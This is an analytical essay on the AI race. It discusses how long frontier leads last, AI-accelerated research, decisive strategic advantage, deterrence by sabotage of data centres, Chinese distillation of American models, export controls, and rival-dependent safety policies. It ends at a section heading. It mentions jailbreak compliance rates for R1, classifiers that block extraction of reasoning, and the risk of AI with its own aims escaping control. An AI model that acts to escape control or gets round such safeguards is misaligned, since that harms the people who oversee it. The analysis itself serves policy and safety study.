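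A sevenfold change in the slope does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more capable through reasoning and other training that loss does not capture. The old slope therefore understates how fast the models were improving then. The shape of the curve could also be a result of how OpenAI measured it, which Zvi doubts but does not rule out.

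OpenAI attributes most of the 2026 improvement to long-running research and investments in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. A base model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. It expects further new abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Its unreleased model has a loss of about 0.73, and if the new trend continues, loss would fall to that range in two to four months.

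In a rare direct comparison between two companies, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same text, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model and 0.06 higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Microsoft would need four and a half months to match Astra's loss at OpenAI's current rate of improvement, and more than two and a half years at OpenAI's rate before February.

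### When the follower speeds up too

Suppose that a leader and a follower each gain 15 ECI points a year and the leader is four months ahead. The leader reaches 175 points when the follower is at 170. At 175, a company's models become good enough to double the speed of its research, so the leader now gains 30 points a year. The follower gets to 175 four months later. The table shows what happens if it then speeds up too, and if it cannot, for instance because it lacks the chips to run enough AI researchers.

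| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's level | Gap if the follower speeds up at 175 | Lead | Gap if the follower never speeds up | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 5 points | 4 months | 5 points | 4 months |
| 4 | 185 | 10 points | 4 months | 10 points | 8 months |
| 8 | 195 | 10 points | 4 months | 15 points | 12 months |
| 12 | 205 | 10 points | 4 months | 20 points | 16 months |

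If the follower retraces the leader's path, the lead stays at four months and the gap doubles. If the follower cannot speed up, the gap keeps growing and the lead grows by a month every month.

In month four, the two companies are at the same levels in both cases, so scores alone cannot distinguish a lead of four months from one of eight. The difference matters a great deal to a leader considering a pause, because if it stopped work that month, a follower able to speed up would catch up in four months, while one unable to would need eight. The widening gap therefore does not by itself show that the leader has gained time for safety work. By contrast, backward-looking estimates, the usual kind, understate the lead when the follower cannot speed up. In month 12, they would show a lag of eight months, half the true lead.

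A third possibility is that the follower uses the leader's model for its research instead of waiting for its own to improve. If the leader sold its 175-point model immediately, and the follower could use it for research just as well, both would speed up at the same time. The gap would stay at 5 points and the lead would fall to two months.

The length of a lead in months is also a poor measure of how much safety work fits into it. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, a developer can do in four months what would have taken eight at the earlier pace. OpenAI expects AI to contribute to alignment and monitoring, but doubts that these will progress quickly enough to make it safe to do pretraining research at the full possible speed. Safety also gets a small share of the resources. According to Mint, it received about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development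 in a sample week in July.

So far the two leading American companies do not seem to be diverging. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic about a year later, and in November 2026 they tied on the ECI. nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic is now the faster of the two, but only because it was already slightly faster before either sped up. The gap with Chinese developers is harder to interpret. It doubled on the Artificial Analysis index between June and November, as expected from the example, but the index's tests changed in between.

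### Reasons for a lead to grow

Compute is the strongest reason a short lead might grow. As long as people do the research, a company with ten times the chips cannot simply hire ten times as many good researchers. Once AI does much of the work, the company can run ten times as many AI researchers, or let each of them think for longer. Using AI for research is already expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median researcher there said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months, a trade-off that followers with few chips actually have to make.

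The company with the best model tends to earn the most, and it can spend that money on chips to improve its models further, which brings in more revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Two things weaken this feedback loop. Investors also fund companies that are behind, and serving customers takes up chips that could have gone to research.

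A company that withholds a model keeps the model's help with research to itself. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from their best internal model that they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Self-reports are poor measures of productivity. But if the internal model helps even slightly more than the public one, a company that withholds it is in the position of the leader in the table, while a company that sells it is closer to the leader whose follower speeds up at the same time.

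### Reasons for a lead to shrink

Followers can copy the leader, and AI may make this easier, because a coding agent that can rebuild a method from a few hints saves much of the trial and error. Publishing also helps followers, and OpenAI acknowledged that competitors can see where it stands from its loss record. An engineer who changes jobs can bring along much of what a redacted report leaves out. But copying doesn't provide chips, so it helps most when the follower has compute and lacks ideas.

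The other reason is that research gets harder. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI improved its own software while the number of chips stayed constant. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson use a quantity r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next, and slows if r is below 1. Their central estimate is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

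By the same equation, a constant lead in time can produce a growing or shrinking capability gap, depending on r. Suppose that AI does all the research, the leader's software has just doubled in efficiency in four months, and the follower stays four months behind on the same path. The leader's software starts out twice as efficient as the follower's. If r is 1.2, the leader needs under ten months for the next eightfold improvement, and its software is by then 2.6 times as efficient as the follower's. If r is 0.8, it needs about 17 months, and its software is by then only 1.5 times as efficient.

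Since 1.2 is so close to 1, small errors in r matter. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes one source of error. Some inventions help large training runs much more than small ones, so part of what looks like better algorithms comes from growing compute, which would stay fixed in this kind of explosion. In a hypothetical example, a company triples its training compute in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold, but would have found only 2.5-fold at the old scale. A correction of that size would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson expects the real correction to be much smaller, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow less in that time. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures they hold that would settle the question.

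The value of a short lead depends on what drives the acceleration as well as how fast it is. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops that need only better software, those that also need better chip designs, and those that need more chip factories. A software loop could run within months inside a single company, on the hardware it already has. The other loops take years and involve chipmakers and heavy industry in several countries, so more parties would share in the gains and have time to respond. On this account, a lead of a few months matters most if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

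### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) how large a lead a project would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as an advantage in technology and other resources big enough to make complete world domination possible. Whether only one project gains it depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project with a three-month lead would finish a one-week takeoff before any other project started one, but the same lead would hardly matter if the takeoff lasted twenty years, because many projects would go through it together. If the takeoff lasted several months, either outcome is possible.

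To get an idea of realistic leads, Bostrom tabulated when different countries acquired a number of strategic technologies. Some of the entries, for the first two countries only, are these:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
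| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Lags of a few months to a few years were normal, and today's AI leads are at the short end of that range. The length of a lag also depends on when one counts the follower as having caught up, as it does with AI models. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb like the American one until 1955, and counting that test instead of its 1953 device would make the lag three years. The first American in space made a 15-minute flight, and no American went into orbit until ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

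### The nuclear monopoly

For four years the United States was the only country that could make an atomic bomb, and its officials disagreed widely about how long this would last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it might be 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's wartime science, had written in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. They were right, but the government did not plan on their estimate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and on 20 September the CIA was still reporting that the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953.

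The United States misjudged the length of its lead by years, and for some weeks after the lead ended, part of its government did not know. Those who expected a long monopoly relied heavily on Soviet shortages of uranium and industrial skill. But the Soviet Union found more uranium than they had assumed, and its spies inside the Manhattan Project enabled it to closely copy the American plutonium design for its first bomb. Forecasts of an AI lead that rely on a rival's shortage of chips could similarly be wrong if the rival gets more chips than expected or steals the leader's designs.

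Even a complete monopoly on atomic weapons did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, or at least it never used the monopoly as one. In the middle of 1946 it had only about nine bombs, none of them assembled, and faced a Soviet army in the middle of Europe. The stockpile had grown to well over a hundred by 1949, so the advantage was greatest just before the monopoly ended. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. A leader with superhuman AI might face a shorter delay between having the technology and having enough of it, since it could run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allowed.

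### The threat of sabotage

A rival that expects the gap to become decisive has a reason to act before it does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this already creates a form of deterrence between states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, others will sabotage the project, because the likely results are a dominant rival or an AI that nobody controls, and either would threaten their survival. They could begin with spying and covert interference with training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. The expectation of sabotage should deter any state from making the attempt. The paper recommends keeping the threat credible and limited, for example by building data centres away from cities and making clear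 how states would respond to each kind of provocation.

In the worked example, the follower that will speed up in four months can expect to stay four months behind, so it might do better to wait than to attack the leader. The other follower cannot speed up and will fall further behind every month. Sabotage will also get harder as the leader's cyber defences improve, so this follower's best time to attack is early. Measures that hold a rival back permanently, as chip controls might, therefore lengthen the leader's safety margin but also give the rival more reason to sabotage the leader.

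Critics doubt that states could detect the AI progress they would need to deter. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress in algorithms, that a breakthrough may come faster than intelligence services can detect it, and that more intrusive spying could itself cause a crisis. Evidence from 2026 supports the first worry. METR needed 11 weeks and the company's cooperation to estimate Anthropic's speed, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3. A government relying on fragments of stolen information could mistake a doubling in speed for the start of a takeoff, or miss a takeoff altogether.

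Critics have also objected to the comparison with nuclear deterrence, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate after one. MAIM requires it to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone, and to be confident that the strike will work and will not start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed precise red lines or perfect information, only a serious enough risk of being stopped.

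Past sabotage suggests that the effects may not last. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear work had lacked clear direction before the raid, and that afterwards Saddam Hussein set up a secret programme to build a weapon, with far more staff and money. Model weights and research code are easier to back up than a reactor is to rebuild, so an attack on a data centre would probably reduce the leader's compute, shorten its lead by some months, and give it a strong reason to hide its next project better.

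## How Chinese developers caught up, from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Chinese developers have kept the American lead short without sabotaging anyone. They learned from American research, trained on the answers of American models, rented American chips abroad and invented methods of their own. A leader that wants to lengthen its lead needs to know how much each contributed, because it can block only some of them.

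### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It was a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1, and it matched o1-preview's scores on several benchmarks about four months after o1-preview achieved them. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. US technology shares fell sharply a week after R1's release.

Investors were alarmed mainly by DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out earlier research. In September 2026 three US security agencies said that it also left out the cost of data DeepSeek had obtained through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek used outputs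 from American models to train both V3 and R1.

R1's success changed the plans of other Chinese companies. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K2.5 in January 2026. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones in May 2025, and forecast that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030.

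Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely on sale (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). American technology shares fell again. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it was running short of chips to serve them (The Korea Times, 2026, *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints*). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

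### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Kratsios also said the company had acquired Nvidia GB300 servers, which US rules keep out of China, and had used such chips in Thailand.

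Anthropic had made similar complaints before. In February it said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. In June it accused Alibaba as well.

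Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied the charge in an interview with Chinese state media, Egypt Independent reports, and the company told another Chinese outlet that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), saying that Washington had no evidence, that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for the accusation to make sense, and that many American companies distil Chinese models themselves. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

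The public evidence for distillation comes from K3's answers. Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, analysed them and found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share. This suggests that its training data contained text written by Claude. It does not show which Claude model wrote the text, how much there was, or whether Moonshot collected it through fraudulent accounts. Claude's answers are widely available on the web, and a model can learn to call itself Claude from them.

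The ministry's point about timing somewhat weakens the claim about Fable. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June, less than seven weeks before K3 came out, and had to withdraw it for part of that time. Training a model of K3's size takes months, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stages of the work. The timing does not rule out distillation from older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer.

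### Inventing and imitating

Developers with little compute have a strong reason to find methods that save it, and DeepSeek has found several. One reduces the memory a model needs to process a long text, and another reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that companies with fewer chips can invent faster than companies with more. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and some inventions help only at a scale that a small company cannot test. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, the scaling laws that predict its performance, and reasoning models.

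Followers also learn methods from the leader's papers and former staff, and sometimes knowing that a result is possible is enough. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after Roger Bannister first did in 1954. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, though Anthropic had more resources and talent than a typical follower.

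There is only weak evidence that staff moves help Chinese developers in particular. Researchers move in both directions between leading companies and smaller ones, and most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay in the United States. Published research also helps both sides. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and examine its open weights, while DeepSeek cannot examine Claude's weights.

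Economists call such benefits to competitors spillovers. Epoch AI quotes an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. This benefit is real but far too small to make up for a rival having ten times the compute. Followers also still have to do most of their own research. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy what worked.

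### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger one called the teacher. The student learns most when it sees the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, totaling some four billion tokens, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The results show how much of R1's ability students of different sizes retained.

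| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches its teacher on MATH, a set of competition problems that strong models now solve easily, but scores 24 points lower on the harder AIME problems and 22 points lower on GPQA's science questions. A distilled model can therefore come close to the leader on easy tests while trailing it by much more on hard ones.

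The quantity of data is not much of an obstacle. If each exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested, the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would total 34 billion tokens, more than eight times what DeepSeek used for the Qwen models.

Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach a broad set of capabilities several times over, but probably not tenfold. If it reduced the compute needed by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would in effect have two-fifths. That developer would still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Distillation mainly helps a follower catch up. To overtake the developer whose model it distills, a follower needs something that developer lacks, though overtaking is easier from a few months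 behind than from two years.

### Why being second can be cheaper

A leader pays for its failed experiments as well as its successful ones. A follower that knows what worked can skip many of the failures, and for the price of a subscription it can train its own model on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets a team pay for one expensive query and use the answer repeatedly, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The practice is legal and common elsewhere. The dispute is over whether companies used false accounts and broke the terms of access.

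Cheap imitation also reduces what the leader can earn from being first. Osmonbekov (2026) linked the dispute with Alibaba to the question, for buyers of Anthropic's shares, of whether a frontier company's advantage is defensible at all. If a rival can sell most of the same capability a few months later at a fraction of the price, the leader has only those months to recover its research costs. It then has less money for the next model and less reason to spend any of the months on safety.

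### Free weights and low prices

A follower cannot charge the leader's price for a weaker model, but it can give the weights away. This brings in users who would not have paid and lets other companies supply the chips, which matters a great deal to a developer that is short of them. Moonshot turned away subscribers in K3's first week, but once it published the weights, which it had promised to do by 27 July, anyone with enough hardware could run K3 without using Moonshot's. Moonshot can also earn money through partners such as the software firm Chinasoft, with which it has agreed to share the revenue from business agents built on Kimi models.

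The research institute Stanford HAI finds that the leading Chinese open-weight developers focus on efficient models that customers can adapt, and considers it uncertain whether their business strategies will last. Some have already pulled back from open releases. Alibaba, for example, keeps its best models closed and offers its large Qwen 4 model only as a paid service.

Chinese developers also compete with one another, and these domestic rivals may be a more immediate threat than the leader. Shares in Zhipu fell by 28% on the day after K3's launch and by another 20% on the next trading day, a total loss of 42%. On the Sunday in between, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and said that only Fable 5 was better. A follower under pressure from domestic rivals would have reason to hurry even if the American leaders slowed down.

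### Chips to buy and chips to rent

The US government has tried to lengthen the lead mainly by limiting China's access to chips. It first restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said they were meant to protect national security by limiting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The controls also slowed Chinese commercial AI developers, which has since become a more explicit aim.

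The rules covered sales of chips but did not clearly cover rental. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best processors but could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on processors rented abroad. Others smuggled the hardware, and US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

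A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent without a licence. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it will give a company headquartered in China more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit counts linked data centres together and applies to chips already installed if their use changes. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that Moonshot had been asking European data centres for clusters of at least 8,000 newer chips, more than ten times the limit. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

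Beijing has itself made the chip shortage worse. After President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Chinese authorities blocked imports at the border to protect domestic chipmakers. Those chipmakers are far from being able to replace Nvidia's chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running a model.

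### Hiding the reasoning

Chip controls do not stop distillation, so the American companies have built their own defences. Distillers gain most from the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a model trained on it can learn how to reach answers as well as the answers themselves. Anthropic now restricts access to Claude's reasoning, uses a classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans or limits users who keep trying. In October it said that distillers were getting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

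That figure can include only the extraction that Anthropic detects, but reports about Chinese developers suggest that the defences work. The Standard's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* cites a person familiar with Z.AI who blamed the defences in part for the delay of its GLM-5.5 model. Another source said that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. Google was about a month behind the leaders in October, and Meta was about three months behind in September. A leader therefore gains little from protecting its own models while companies just behind it don't protect theirs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about distillation attempts since April.

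The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the defences also cost money, with Anthropic saying it has turned away significant revenue. Existing export controls do not cover distillation, so the government could add penalties, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. But the administration has avoided a general attack on open-weight models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that it defends open development while accusing particular Chinese companies of theft. Nearly 200 American start-ups had asked the administration not to cut off their access to Chinese models.

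### Forecasts of a wider gap

The two kinds of restriction affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation will have an effect sooner, because developers use other models' answers in post-training, the later stage that improves a model's skills for intermediate releases. Limits on rented chips will mostly affect pretraining, the much larger first stage, and therefore the next generation of flagship models.

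Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put the release of Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027.

Longer intervals between releases increase a follower's average lag, even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as the last. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, K3 was about five months behind the frontier when it came out. If Moonshot released a model that close to the frontier every six months, its lag would grow from five months to eleven between releases, averaging eight. With a release every year, the lag would grow to seventeen months and average eleven. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce these figures. China's overall lag would grow less than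 Moonshot's because other Chinese developers would release models in between.

Other forecasts are broadly similar. Tom's Hardware expects a gap of up to nine months. In April, before the new restrictions, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It quoted Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, as saying that the gap might already be widening. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined measures a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

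Forecasts for the next several years depend on whether Chinese chips improve. Zhang Yi, who runs a Chinese research firm, expects the restrictions to speed up the switch to domestic chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge calls 2027 the critical year for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Better algorithms could also help. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

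### The case for locking in a lead

Anthropic made the fullest argument for such measures in May 2026, six months before the rental rule. Its *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes on chips and distillation, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't have models like the American ones released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes are still open, and Chinese models are level with American ones or a few months behind.

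The argument starts from an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that with tighter rules America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That advantage would compound as models took over more of the research. Anthropic gives no calculation to show that 11 times the compute would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, so the range is best read as a judgment. Moonshot's expected delays would put that one company close to 12 months behind on average, but only if it lost all its overseas chips.

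Anthropic also argues that a close race would be destabilising and bad for safety, because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead, in its view, would give democracies time to set rules and strengthen the United States' position in safety negotiations with China. As evidence of the danger, it notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. It also notes that a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when tested with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

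These figures show that Chinese developers took fewer precautions, but not that they did so because the race was close. The same companies might have been just as careless if they had been two years behind. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its competitors, so although its argument may be right, evidence from other sources would be useful.

### Doubts about the lead and the race

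The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied in his newsletter ChinAI with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objects first to the deadline. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, but the decisive year had since become 2028. If AI takes a decade or more to change national power, controls that push China to build its own chip industry could do more harm than good.

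The part of this objection about capabilities is weaker than it was in May, because METR has since found that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, and the AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. The part about use is stronger. Anthropic thinks a government could field new military capabilities within weeks, but Ding found that armed forces took decades to absorb electricity. Cybersecurity may be an exception, because a model can act there without new factories or equipment. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

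Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding teams can reduce the danger at high levels of capability. But that result concerns the number of teams when each knows only its own capability. In the same model, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions, which supports Anthropic's view. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports Ding's doubt better, because in it a leader far ahead is less willing to wait for its follower. Ding adds that tighter chip controls make cooperation on safety harder, including any use of the chips themselves to verify an agreement. Anthropic also wants such cooperation, but expects a large lead to make it easier.

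The two sides also disagree about how a rival responds to being left behind. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed the theory of deterrence by sabotage, expect rivals to attack the leader's data centres if it seeks such an advantage.

Another doubt is whether China is in the same race. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese companies may be aiming for models that are cheap for what they can do, and Beijing is encouraging distillation to spread AI through China's factories. Anthropic partly agrees. It treats adoption at home and sales abroad as separate contests, and thinks China could win enough in them to outweigh having weaker models. If so, a lead of 12 to 24 months in capability would not settle the competition Anthropic describes.

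Chinese aims may also be changing. China has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Epoch AI sees signs of more interest in human-level AI in the country's latest five-year plan. In Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026), one specialist in Chinese AI called K3 a risky attempt to change the image of Chinese models as a cheap alternative. Moonshot is still looking for the chips to train K3's successor.

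## Safety policies that depend on rivals, and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

A leader that holds a model back for safety loses ground to followers that don't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tried to decide in advance how to handle this, publishing safety policies in which some promises depend on what competitors do. A promise to be careful only while ahead no longer applies once a company loses its lead, so the wording of these promises matters most when the race is close.

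### OpenAI's two clauses

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of the race would leave too little time for safety precautions. A typical trigger for the promise would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements. But the Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

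OpenAI has no obligation under the promise while it leads. If it is clearly behind a careful rival, it has to stop competing. The promise is harder to apply in a close race. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 55% chance. The rival passes the two-year test, but OpenAI could reasonably deny that the rival will get there first. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival counted as safety-conscious. According to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, the leading companies may already be inside the two-year window, but Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that the promise would have little effect even if OpenAI still stood by it.

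OpenAI's 2018 promise to step aside and help a leading rival probably no longer holds. The company published new principles in April 2026 that leave the promise out, as Euronews (2026) reported, although the 2018 text was still on its website in June. In a blog post earlier in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. His argument is a reason to distrust any single winner, including one that OpenAI would be helping. But a follower that refuses to step aside also keeps up the pressure on the leader. In the 2013 model, a follower's promise to step aside makes the leader safer only if the follower cannot take it back.

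OpenAI's other clause on rivals is in the *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for models that could cause severe harm. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

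The condition about overall risk works better for misuse than for loss of control. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a second one may add little danger, but a second model with aims of its own would add danger regardless of what the first one did.

The clause in OpenAI's framework treats leaders and followers alike, but a longer lead delays when a leader can use it, because a careless follower cannot release a high-risk system until it can build one. If OpenAI reaches that level six months before such a follower, it cannot use the clause to relax its stricter rules for at least six months. With a one-month lead, it might be able to do so after only one month. The relevant competitor is the least careful one that can reach that level, which could be an open-weight developer well behind Anthropic and Google. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as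 the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, which suggests that the clause was still in force.

### Anthropic's three commitments

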